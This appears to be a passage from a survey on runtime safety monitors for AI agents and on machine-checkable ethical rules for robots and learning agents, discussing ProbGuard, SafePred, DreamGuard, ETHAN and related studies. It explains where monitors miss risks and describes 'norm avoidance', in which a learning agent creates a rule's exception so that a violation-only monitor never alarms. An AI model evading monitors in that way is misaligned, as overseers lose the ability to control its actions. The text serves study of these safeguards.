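1. An expert writes a few yes-or-no statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and marks the unsafe combinations.
2. The program records runs of the agent, converts each moment into a list of answers and counts how often one list follows another.
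3. It turns the counts into probabilities. If state $s$ occurred $n(s)$ times, $s'$ followed it $n(s,s')$ times, and the expert considers $k(s)$ next states possible, the estimate is $\frac{n(s,s')+1}{n(s)+k(s)}$. The added 1 keeps possible but unobserved events above zero.
4. During operation, the program calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this is below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

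The result is a Markov chain, which has no separate actions. It describes what this agent usually does next, so it combines the agent's behaviour with that of its surroundings.

In the office example, let $A$ be the state in which the spreadsheet is still in its internal folder and $B$ the state in which it is in the shared folder. Suppose that in 30 recorded runs from $A$, the agent finished safely 18 times and moved to $B$ 12 times. From $B$, it finished safely nine times and created the public link three times. With one added to each count, the estimated probability of staying safe is $10/14$, or 71 percent, from $B$, and $19/32 + 13/32 \times 10/14$, or 88 percent, from $A$. With $\theta = 0.8$, the monitor reacts after the agent copies the spreadsheet to the shared folder but before it creates the link, while with $\theta = 0.9$ it reacts in $A$, before the agent has done anything.

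Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs per task to estimate each chain:

| Response to a warning | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
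| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The low completion rates at strict thresholds are unsurprising because, without a monitor, the agent stays safe in only about 59 percent of runs. Even a perfectly calibrated monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore stop many runs at the start. The predictions are still useful. Stopping half of all runs at random would reduce the unsafe rate to about 20 percent and completion to 30 percent, while ProbGuard with a threshold of 0.5 had a similar unsafe rate and completed 41 percent. Re-prompting the agent gave a better balance between safety and completion than stopping it, but the recorded runs contained no warnings, so they provide no evidence about how the agent behaves after one.

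In a second test, on the Apollo driving simulator, the monitor gave no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3 and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest average warning time was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

Thirty runs are also far fewer than a formal guarantee requires. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the risk within 0.1 at 95 percent confidence requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks under their general bound. Even that guarantee assumes that the current symbolic state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the expert's list doesn't mention private data, the monitor can't distinguish a delivery schedule from a list of home addresses. Each statement added to the list can double the number of states, so 20 statements allow about a million.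 ProbGuard's tests did not include agents that work with files or websites.

### Asking a language model what will happen

A language model can make predictions about a screen or a folder without a list of symbolic states. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for delayed harm. In one example, an agent needs a different version of Python for a project and changes the version that the operating system uses. The project then runs, but other programs break later.

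SafePred's predictor receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of rules that a language model has extracted from safety documents. In a single reply, it predicts what will change on the screen, how the action will affect the rest of the task and which rules the action would break. It also suggests a safer way to continue. A fixed formula turns the list of broken rules into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives the suggestion, revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

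Chen and colleagues predict long-term consequences with a single description instead of a rollout because they consider step-by-step predictions unreliable when web pages change or attackers insert new content. The description has no fixed horizon, and the score measures severity instead of probability, so the simulation lemma can't bound the error and a designer can't set a limit such as "at most a 1 percent chance of disclosure".

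They tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o and a predictor based on Qwen3-Max. OS-Harm contains tasks on a desktop computer, and WASP contains web tasks with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a page to redirect the agent. The table also includes HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that checks only the current situation:

| Guardrail | Followed the rules, OS-Harm | Task success, OS-Harm | Followed the rules, WASP | Task success, WASP |
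|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The evidence on delayed harm is weaker than these totals suggest. Chen and colleagues classify 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. They list SafePred's success rate on these tasks as 35 percent, but no whole number of successes out of 44 gives that figure. The 35 percent is the rate for the whole benchmark. The remaining results imply that the agent succeeded on 11 of the 44 tasks (25 percent) with SafePred, compared with ten without a guardrail.

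SafePred was also only slightly better than HarmonyGuard at recognising unsafe steps in recorded WASP runs, with an accuracy of 90.6 percent against 89.5 percent. Much of its advantage in task success probably comes from the advice it gives the agent. When Chen and colleagues removed the step-by-step advice, the agent still followed the rules in all 44 long-term tasks but completed only seven.

The extra checks raised the average token count per task on OS-Harm from about 133,000 to 248,000 and nearly tripled the running time. Tokens are the pieces of text a language model reads and writes. A smaller predictor, SafePred-8B, brought rule-following to 94 percent on OS-Harm, but its training examples came from the same benchmark.

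In the failures that Chen and colleagues describe, the predictor failed to distinguish harmless text on the screen from a real risk. They attribute this partly to vague rules. When rules are vague, even a correct prediction that the supplier will receive the spreadsheet doesn't settle whether sending it is allowed.

### A running risk score

Writing out a prediction takes several seconds. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) avoids this delay by predicting in compressed form. A language model converts the task, the agent's latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers, without writing any text. A small recurrent network, similar to the one in DreamerV3, combines these lists with a fixed-size memory of the run and predicts the state after the action.

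Two further networks use the predicted state. One scores the risk that the action causes harm immediately, and the other scores the risk that the run is heading towards harm. The second network's training labels rise as the first harmful step approaches. The label is 0 up to four steps before that step, 0.26 three steps before, 0.51 two steps before, and 1 from one step before onwards.

A single mildly suspicious step shouldn't stop the agent, so DreamGuard calculates two averages of the heading-for-harm score. The running average $p_{\text{run}}$ gives less weight to older steps, and the recent average $p_{\text{rec}}$ covers only the last few. With $p_{\text{now}}$ as the score for immediate harm, the combined score is, leaving out adjustable weights,

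$$S = 1-(1-p_{\text{now}})(1-p_{\text{run}})(1-p_{\text{rec}}).$$

With invented scores, the office agent's run could look like this:

| Proposed action | Heading for harm | Running average | Recent average | Immediate harm | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the spreadsheet | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Copy it to the shared folder | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Create the public link | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

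If the limit on the combined score is 0.5, the guardrail interrupts the run before the agent creates the link, although no other score in the table is above 0.45. The formula treats two averages of the same numbers as independent evidence, so the combined score is not a probability of harm. Lin and colleagues therefore use a conformal method to set the limit from the scores of known safe runs. The guardrail also blocks an action outright if its score for immediate harm exceeds a separate limit.

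DreamGuard took an average of 25 milliseconds per check across four benchmarks, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred. On SafetyDrift, one of the four, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3 percent of unsafe runs. This was probably 26 of 27 runs, since all the detection rates Lin and colleagues list for SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27. They had trained and calibrated DreamGuard on different runs from the same benchmark. On ASSE-Security, where most harms are immediate, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 34.8 percent of unsafe runs.

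The early warnings on SafetyDrift came 3.63 steps before the harm on average, so some must have come at least four steps ahead, where the training label is zero. In these cases, DreamGuard may have recognised the type of task without forecasting the harm itself. But prediction did help on ASSE-Security. When Lin and colleagues scored the current state instead of the predicted next one, false alarms rose from 9.8 to 25.4 percent of safe runs. False alarms varied between benchmarks, from 3.7 percent of safe runs on SafetyDrift to 29.4 percent on AgentDojo, which tests tool-using agents with prompt injections.

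These tests used recorded runs. Lin and colleagues also connected several guardrails to a working agent based on GPT-5.1, with simulated tools and 100 cases from ASSE-Security, 48 of them unsafe and 52 harmless. The safety rate is the share of unsafe cases that the agent and guardrail handled safely, and utility is the share of harmless tasks completed:

| Guardrail | Safety rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
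| None | 18.75% | 94.23% |
| SafePred | 41.67% | 67.31% |
| TS-Guard | 66.67% | 90.38% |
| DreamGuard | 72.92% | 90.38% |

DreamGuard handled 35 of the 48 unsafe cases safely. TS-Guard, a model trained to check individual tool calls, handled only three fewer and had the same utility. SafePred did much worse here than in its own tests, which used different tasks and a different agent.

### More prediction without more safety

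Comparing an agent with and without a guardrail doesn't show which part of the guardrail helped. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, therefore compared three settings:

- *No prediction:* the agent acts without an external predictor.
- *Optional prediction:* the agent can ask a language model about a planned action and is free to ignore the answer.
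- *Enforced prediction:* the guardrail checks each eligible action and sends rejected ones back for revision, as SafePred does.

Some guardrails also intervene in other ways. For example, Zhao and colleagues report that SafeMCP combines look-ahead with a filter on the tools the agent may use.

They ran four models in two environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital workflows with limits on tools, files and the flow of information, and IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks. The same model normally served as agent and predictor. Each cell of the table gives the results without prediction, with optional prediction and with enforced prediction, in that order. The HarnessAudit figures are scores out of 100. For IS-Bench, "safe success" is the percentage of runs in which the checks confirmed both success and safety:

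| Model | HarnessAudit: safety | HarnessAudit: completion | IS-Bench: safe success | IS-Bench: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
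| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

In the digital workflows, enforced prediction raised the safety score of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Optional prediction lowered it for Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. The drop for Qwen3.5-27B is probably real, because its score also fell with two other predictors, by 5.9 and 4.8 points. In the household tasks, enforced prediction helped Gemini-3.7-Flash considerably but lowered safe success for the other three models.

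Some of these differences may be chance. In IS-Bench, GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success fell from 27.5 to 22.0 percent when it could ask a predictor, but it never did, so forecasts can't explain the drop, though the mention of an extra tool in its instructions might. Since safe success can fall by 5.5 points without any forecasts, the declines of 0.6 and 1.5 points under enforced prediction are weak evidence that forecasts do harm. GLM-5.3-Flash's decline of 7.1 points is more worrying, and its rate still fell, from 34.1 to 28.2 percent, when Zhao and colleagues counted only the runs whose outcome the checks could determine.

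In HarnessAudit, enforced prediction used an average of about 850,000 tokens per task, compared with about 135,000 without prediction (6.31 times as many). In IS-Bench, it used 3.15 times as many tokens per task as no prediction.

### Risks several actions ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested seven of the predictors separately, giving them the beginnings of recorded runs. The task was to predict whether the proposed action, and particular later ones, would be risky. Counting the proposed action as the first, the predictions extended to the sixth action in HarnessAudit and the third in IS-Bench.

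Several models' risk recall, the share of actual risks that they flagged, dropped sharply after the first action, while their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Zhao and colleagues show these drops only in graphs, without exact numbers. Accuracy can hide such a drop, just as a low average error can hide a rare danger. If five of 100 actions are risky and a predictor flags only one of them, with no false alarms, its accuracy is 96 percent but its recall is 20 percent.

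The decline in recall varied. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, had comparatively stable recall on later actions when it judged them directly, and some of the IS-Bench curves recovered at the third action. In HarnessAudit, however, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall at every later action than at the first, whichever rules and prediction method it used.

The test is harder than predicting what an action does, because the predictor must also predict what the agent will do afterwards. Even a predictor that is right about what a public link does will miss the disclosure if it predicts that the office agent will delete the addresses before creating the link. The same difficulty arises for a guardrail whenever the harm depends on the agent's later choices.

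### Rejections without a reason

Zhao and colleagues then damaged the predictions on purpose. In the enforced setting, they removed the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text or filler, or garbled its key words. These four changes kept the predictor's risk judgment. A fifth change reversed the judgment as well, so that the guardrail rejected actions the predictor considered safe and permitted those it considered risky. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B in HarnessAudit:

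| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |

The agent still became safer by this measure when the explanations were irrelevant, though it completed less of its work without a correct one. This does not show that the predictions were useless, because the guardrail still had the original risk judgment. The effect also differed between models. When the explanation was missing, irrelevant or garbled, safety rose above its normal level for GLM-5.3-Flash but fell for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

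The reversed predictions suggest that some of the gain comes from interruption alone. Most actions are harmless, so a guardrail that rejects actions that look safe stops nearly everything, and the agent breaks few rules because it does little. With reversed predictions, Gemini-3.7-Flash reached a safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. The study doesn't compare the normal guardrail with one that rejects actions at random equally often. That comparison would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right actions to reject.

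Zhao and colleagues also replaced the prediction with a trial run of each action in a separate copy of the environment, which should remove most of the error in predicting a single step. The safety score rose from 72.2 with normal predictions to 82.4 for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but changed by no more than a point for Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. Some violations remained in all three models.

The recorded runs show how an agent can misuse a forecast. In one, the agent requested a forecast before filing a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and filed the report unchanged. The benchmark recorded a breach of the access rules. In another, an agent was about to pour water from a kettle beside a live power strip. The guardrail rejected the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor gave a risk of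 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, although the strip was still on. The guardrail permitted the action, and the run failed the safety check.

The online tests in these four studies used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and the four models in the main comparison by Zhao and colleagues, none of which was among the strongest models available in late 2026. A stronger agent might benefit less from an external predictor because it notices more risks itself. In one of these tests, an agent without a predictor switched off an electric fan before cleaning it. But skill at a task did not ensure safety in IS-Bench. Without a predictor, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 99 percent of its tasks there, but only 28 percent with confirmed safety.

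## Turning an ethical dilemma into something a program can check

When a shield or a guardrail rejects an action, the agent needs an acceptable alternative, and sometimes there isn't one. Suppose a worker at the packing station has a deep cut, and the warehouse robot is in the storeroom with a first-aid kit. The site has two rules. The robot must not take a route with more than a 1 percent chance of ending in the work area. If someone is injured, it must choose an action that will normally get a kit to them within five steps. As before, the ramp takes three steps and has a 5 percent chance of a slide, while the safe corridor takes ten steps.

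### A verdict that depends on two lists

Let $A(s)$ be the set of actions available in state $s$, and let $R$ be the list of rules. For each action $a$, a program can collect the rules that the action breaks:

$$V(s,a)=\{\,r\in R : a \text{ breaks } r \text{ in } s\,\}.$$

The state is an ethical dilemma if $A(s)$ contains at least one action and $V(s,a)$ is non-empty for every action in $A(s)$. The robot in the storeroom faces one:

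| Action | Risk rule | Aid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Take the ramp | Broken (5% risk) | Kept |
| Take the corridor | Kept | Broken (ten steps) |
| Wait | Kept | Broken |

If the robot can also phone a colleague who is standing next to another kit, the dilemma disappears. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) makes the same point with an agent who must choose between killing Alice and killing Bob. A third action that avoids the choice removes the dilemma. The paper also assigns each action a level of sacrifice and limits how much is acceptable, so a third action that exceeds the limit need not remove the dilemma.

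Adding an action to the list can end a dilemma but never create one, so if the designer leaves out the phone call, the program will report dilemmas that don't exist. Adding a rule can create a dilemma but never end one. If the designer leaves out the aid rule, the program will report no conflict, and the robot will take the corridor while the worker bleeds.

The verdict also depends on whether a rule concerns acts or outcomes. "Never use the ramp while people are in the work area" concerns an act, so using the ramp then breaks the rule however good the robot's grip is. The 1 percent limit concerns an outcome. If a non-slip mat lowers the slide probability to 0.5 percent, using the ramp satisfies the limit and the dilemma disappears, though it would remain under the rule about acts. With outcome rules, the program can recognise a dilemma only as well as it can predict the outcomes. *Toward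 equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) allows both types of rule, since each principle in its scheme names either an action, such as lying, or a consequence, such as the satisfaction of someone's preferences.

*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) defines a moral dilemma by outcomes alone, as a situation in which every available action has both significantly good and significantly bad consequences. This definition and the rule-based one classify some situations differently. Someone who has promised to be in two places at once must break a promise, but if nobody would mind much, this is a dilemma only under the rule-based definition. A doctor choosing between two permitted treatments with severe side effects faces a dilemma only under the outcome-based one.

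The same paper formalises the doctrine of double effect, which combines both kinds of test. The agent must believe that the action isn't forbidden and that its net benefit exceeds a set amount, and it must intend only the good effects. The last condition is hard to check, because a monitor would need access to the agent's plans as well as its behaviour.

### Whether real dilemmas exist

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can ever face a choice in which every option is wrong. The standard argument against this assumes that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both, and that you are never obliged to do the impossible. When the two things are incompatible, the first assumption implies an obligation that the second rules out. So either incompatible obligations never hold at the same time, or one of the assumptions is false.

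W. D. Ross held that duties such as keeping promises and preventing harm are only *prima facie*, meaning that each one binds unless a weightier one overrides it. A person who follows the weightier duty does nothing wrong. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson build on this idea in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). In one of their cases, a patient asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Respect for the patient's autonomy favours pouring it, while the duty to prevent harm favours refusing. The Andersons would settle the conflict with a principle the robot has learned and instructions from the patient's doctor.

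Bernard Williams rejected the first principle of the argument. Someone who breaks a promise in order to save a life may still regret it and owe an apology, which suggests that the promise still binds them to some degree. Critics reply that people also regret harm they caused through no fault of their own. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a dilemma does not show that a set of rules is inconsistent, as long as a person could obey all the rules in some circumstances. The warehouse rules pass this test because they conflict only when someone is hurt and no other kit is within reach.

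The program's test returns the same result on either view, but the two views differ on what should happen afterwards. For Ross, the ramp is simply the right choice if the duty to help is weightier, while Williams's view allows that the company may still owe something to the workers the robot endangered.

The test also does not determine which action to take. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) distinguishes good and bad, which come in degrees, from right and wrong, which do not. Reasons for and against an action also vary in strength. A program that has information only about which rules each action breaks can report that every action is wrong, but it has to compare the actions by degree to choose one.

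### Simulating each action

In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory based this comparison on predicted harm. Their consequence engine simulates every available action and scores the result for each person and for the robot. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe its logic with example scores of 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If every action is equally safe for the person, the robot chooses among the safe actions as usual. Otherwise the engine permits only the actions least harmful to the person. The robot may then break its normal rules and deliberately bump into someone to keep them from falling into the hole.

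Winfield's group tested this with e-pucks, small, simple robots. One robot had to reach a target while one or two others, standing in for people, moved towards a hole. The stand-ins avoided obstacles, so the first robot could divert them by approaching. With one "person" in danger, it succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent. The results depended on noise, which "person" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both. If two people are in equal danger, the scores don't determine which to help first.

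### A proof about choices, not predictions

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the engine so that a model checker could examine it. The robots in the trials had used a weighted sum that counted progress towards the target alongside danger. The new version applies a strict order. It first keeps the actions with the lowest total harm to people, then narrows those to the ones with the lowest harm to robots. The robot considers its target only after these two steps.

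Dennis and colleagues then replaced the simulator with a program that gave each of four abstract actions any combination of four outcomes: a person falls, a robot falls, a person has a collision, or a robot has one. Each action has 16 possible sets of outcomes, which makes $16^4 = 65{,}536$ combinations for the four actions. The model checker explored them all and showed that whenever the engine selected an action predicted to let the person fall, the other three were predicted to do so too. They proved similar statements about the other outcomes.

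These proofs cover the choice among predicted outcomes, wherever the predictions come from, so they hold even if every prediction is false. If the simulator omits the wax on the ramp, the engine would still choose correctly among the predicted outcomes, but those predictions would be inaccurate.

Even within the test, the proof covers less than it seems to. Each outcome could occur only once per action, but the engine adds up the harm to everyone present. With the example scores, bumping into three people totals 12 and letting one of them fall totals 10, so the engine would let someone fall even though another action would have prevented it.

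Dennis and colleagues also ran the engine in a simulated grid of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and two people beside it. They proved that a person never falls if the robot believes the person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them. They could not prove that nobody ever falls, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. One of the two people fell with a probability of about 72 percent, mainly because the robot always began by moving to a far corner.

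The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it cannot detect a step that leads to a dilemma later. Some harms are hard to simulate. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out that a simulator can predict collisions but is of little use for predicting risks to someone's autonomy.

### Ranking options by the rules they break

ETHAN, a system from 2016, compares plans by the rules they break instead of by scores for harm. Dennis and Fisher, who helped to develop it, describe a case study with unmanned aircraft. In an emergency, a planner proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people" or the Rules of the Air. An ethical policy for the current context then ranks the plans. For example, if the policy treats a collision with people as worse than any breach of the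 Rules of the Air, the aircraft would land on a runway against regulations instead of in a crowded field. Model checking confirmed that ETHAN selects a plan that violates a principle only if all the other available plans are worse. As with the consequence engine, the proof does not check whether the labels are correct.

For a learning agent, the comparison has to happen at every step. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a normative supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2021. The supervisor uses a theorem prover for a logic of obligations with exceptions to remove the actions that break a norm, and the agent takes the best remaining action. If no action complies, a "lesser evil" module scores each action by how much of the norm system it violates, and the supervisor recommends only those with the smallest violation.

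A theorem prover is useful here because some norms only define terms. A warehouse might have one norm that a wet ramp counts as a hazard and another that robots must keep away from hazards. Together they forbid driving down a wet ramp, though neither mentions it. A designer using only penalties would have to find every such combination by hand.

The lesser-evil score depends on how the designer writes the norms. If it were a plain count, splitting the aid rule into three rules (fetch the kit, choose a fast route, report any delay) could triple the weight of helping the injured worker, even though the site's policy had not changed. The designer therefore has to weight or rank the norms, which is the ethical decision the module was supposed to make. The 2022 paper goes beyond filtering and trains the agent to treat compliance as a second objective alongside its task.

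### Obligations that cover a whole policy

A filter judges one action at a time, while some obligations concern everything an agent will do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use expected act utilitarian deontic logic for this. Deontic logic is the logic of what ought to be the case, as distinct from what is. In their version, an agent ought to ensure $\varphi$ if every policy with the highest expected return ensures $\varphi$. The statement $\varphi$ may include a probability, as in "with probability at least 0.99, the robot never enters the work area". The check has three steps:

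1. Calculate the best policy from the known transition probabilities and rewards.
2. Remove every action that this policy does not choose.
3. Use a model checker to find out whether the remaining system satisfies $\varphi$.

With its ordinary delivery rewards and a slide probability of 5 percent, the warehouse robot's best policy takes the ramp and stays out of the work area with probability 0.95. The check for an obligation to stay out with probability 0.99 therefore fails, which in this logic means that the robot has no such obligation. This is an odd use of "ought", because the obligation depends entirely on the rewards. Designers can still use the check to find out whether a reward function leads to the behaviour they consider obligatory. On a model with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, the checks that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas list took between 20 and 25 seconds.

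If the check fails, a second algorithm adjusts the policy. While the probability of satisfying $\varphi$ is too low, it changes the policy in the direction that raises this probability fastest. Once the probability is high enough, it changes the policy to raise the expected return. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested this on a simulated drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in strong wind and has to avoid a playground with probability 0.75. The policy with the highest return, about 142, almost always flew over the playground. The adjusted policy avoided it about 75 percent of the time and had a return of almost 120.

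The algorithm is designed to reach the required probability, not to exceed it, so the drone still flies over the playground on about a quarter of its trips. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the threshold should come from a risk analysis. The threshold cannot be higher than 0.998 in this example, because the wind can blow the drone off any course. A rule that required 0.999 would create a dilemma at the level of policies, since every policy would break it.

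The logic can also express what an agent should do after it has broken a rule, which logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example, an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet isn't full, it ought to make sure someone orders more. A designer who agrees with Williams could use such a rule to make the robot report every descent that endangered the workers.

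When the rewards were unknown, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a shield that blocked forbidden actions during exploration. If the algorithm then followed only the estimated reward, the agent obeyed the rule while the shield was in place but did not learn it, because the shield had always enforced it. Without the shield, the learned policy would have obeyed the rule less than 20 percent of the time on average.

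### Rules with exceptions on a running robot

Checking a policy before use is not enough if the agent changes afterwards. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) argues that agents that learn should also check their own behaviour while they run and correct it when it breaks a rule. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone et al., 2026) instead places the check in a separate program, which enforces rules covering social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements. Each rule has the form "if A holds, do X, unless B holds, in which case do Y", and can have several exceptions.

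In their scenario, a humanoid robot guides diabetes patients through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. The designers used some of its rules to settle a small dilemma in advance. The robot should start the training session, close the door for a patient who wants privacy, and not let anyone exercise in an overheated room. If the room is too warm, the robot asks for permission to leave the door open. If the patient refuses, it closes the door, alerts a nurse and does not start the session. The designers therefore ranked privacy and safety above exercise.

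The order of the exceptions also matters, because the program checks a later exception only if all the earlier ones apply. Under one rule, the robot shows the next exercise when the patient has stopped exercising. The first exception covers patients who did too few repetitions, the second those the robot has already encouraged, and the third those with physical problems caused by the exercise. A patient who finishes every repetition and is now in pain meets the third condition but not the first, so the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and say that another part of the robot's software should handle severe physical problems.

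The scheme divides the robot's situations into three regions. In the ethics-respectful region, no rule calls for a correction. In the ethics-critical region, a rule calls for a correction that the robot can make. In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot cannot get back to acceptable behaviour, either because no rule covers the situation or because the robot fails to do what a rule requires. Experts are supposed to find and remove conflicts between rules before the robot enters service. The scheme has no separate category for a dilemma that nobody foresaw.

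In 750 randomly generated test cases, the program always produced the expected instruction. The expected answers came from the rules themselves, so this shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. In interviews, four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the list and suggested changes, but no patients or nurses took part. The tests also gave the program conditions that a real robot would have to judge for itself, such as whether a patient is distressed or in pain.

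Enforcement added 76 milliseconds on average, of which evaluating the nine rules took only 1.7. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. De Sanctis and colleagues also ran one rule on a real humanoid robot, though that prototype does not yet handle time limits.

### Learning which duty comes first

Writing every priority in advance is a lot of work, so several researchers want the agent to learn some of them. Anderson and Anderson's GenEth system learns a principle from ethicists' judgments about particular cases. As Dennis and Fisher explain, it compares two actions by the differences in their scores on several ethical features. Under the learned principle, an action that is much worse for a patient's privacy might be acceptable if the alternative is slightly worse for the patient's safety. GenEth can then justify a choice by citing the scores and the part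 of the principle that applied.

The master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) combines learned priorities with reinforcement learning. In its example, a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push into dangerous water, and people who have already fallen in. Two default rules link these facts to duties. A person on the bridge is a reason not to push, and a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot treats the duty not to push as a constraint, which a shield can enforce, and the duty to rescue as a task, for which it trains a separate policy.

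The robot may start without either rule. If it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to help, and the robot adds the rule. The judge's feedback can also teach it which duty comes first when it cannot fulfil both. In the prototype, the judge was a rule-based program, so the experiments show that the robot can acquire priorities someone has already written down. Disagreement among human judges would be a harder test.

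Dargasz considers a robot that has learned to put rescue first and therefore pushes one person off the bridge to reach another. Dargasz calls this reasoning arguably sound, though many people would disagree. The ranking also applies regardless of the odds, so the robot would push someone into the water even if the rescue had only a 1 percent chance of success. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and probabilities as a problem for the approach.

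In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) has advisers representing different stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the agent learns to take their conclusions into account. The design builds on Jiminy, an earlier architecture that uses the arguments and preferences of parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the police to resolve dilemmas in which no action complies with the norms. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) also proposes a reason-based architecture that combines neural and symbolic methods.

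When a rule has exceptions, a learning agent may learn to bring about the circumstances in which the rule no longer applies. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Suppose the warehouse bans robots from the ramp unless they are carrying a first-aid kit. A robot that gets more reward by using the ramp could learn to pick up a kit before every delivery. It would never break the rule, so a monitor that checks only for violations would not raise an alarm.

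### A fixed order or a weighted vote

Fixed orderings work best when people agree on what matters most and want to know in advance what the machine will do. The designer can prove that the program follows the order, as with ETHAN, and can explain any choice by naming the rule that determined it. The main objection is that a strict order ignores how much the options differ. If risk to bystanders always comes first, the program will choose a route with a 1.0 percent risk over one with a 1.1 percent risk, even if the detour makes the injured worker wait another hour. Someone also has to choose the order, and different moral theories support different orders.

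*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives several theories a share in the decision. Each theory $i$ has a credence $c_i$, the designer's degree of belief that it is correct, and a learned value $Q_i(s,a)$ for every action. Adding up the values with the credences as weights would be simple, but different theories have no common unit. One of the paper's methods, variance voting, rescales them first. In simplified form, the score of an action is

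$$\sum_i c_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i(s)$ is the theory's average value over the available actions and $\sigma_i$ is the typical spread of its values. A second method, Nash voting, instead trains a voting policy for each theory.

For the storeroom dilemma, suppose one theory counts expected harm and the other forbids endangering people but includes no duty to help:

| Action | Harm theory | Rule theory |
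|---|---|---|
| Take the ramp | −3 | −1 |
| Take the corridor | −20 | 0 |
| Wait | −40 | 0 |

With a plain weighted sum, the robot takes the ramp if the credence in the harm theory is above 6 percent. If the rule theory scores the same violation as −1,000 instead of −1, the credence has to be above 98 percent. The rule theory provides no basis for choosing between these scores. With variance voting, the threshold is about 65 percent in both cases.

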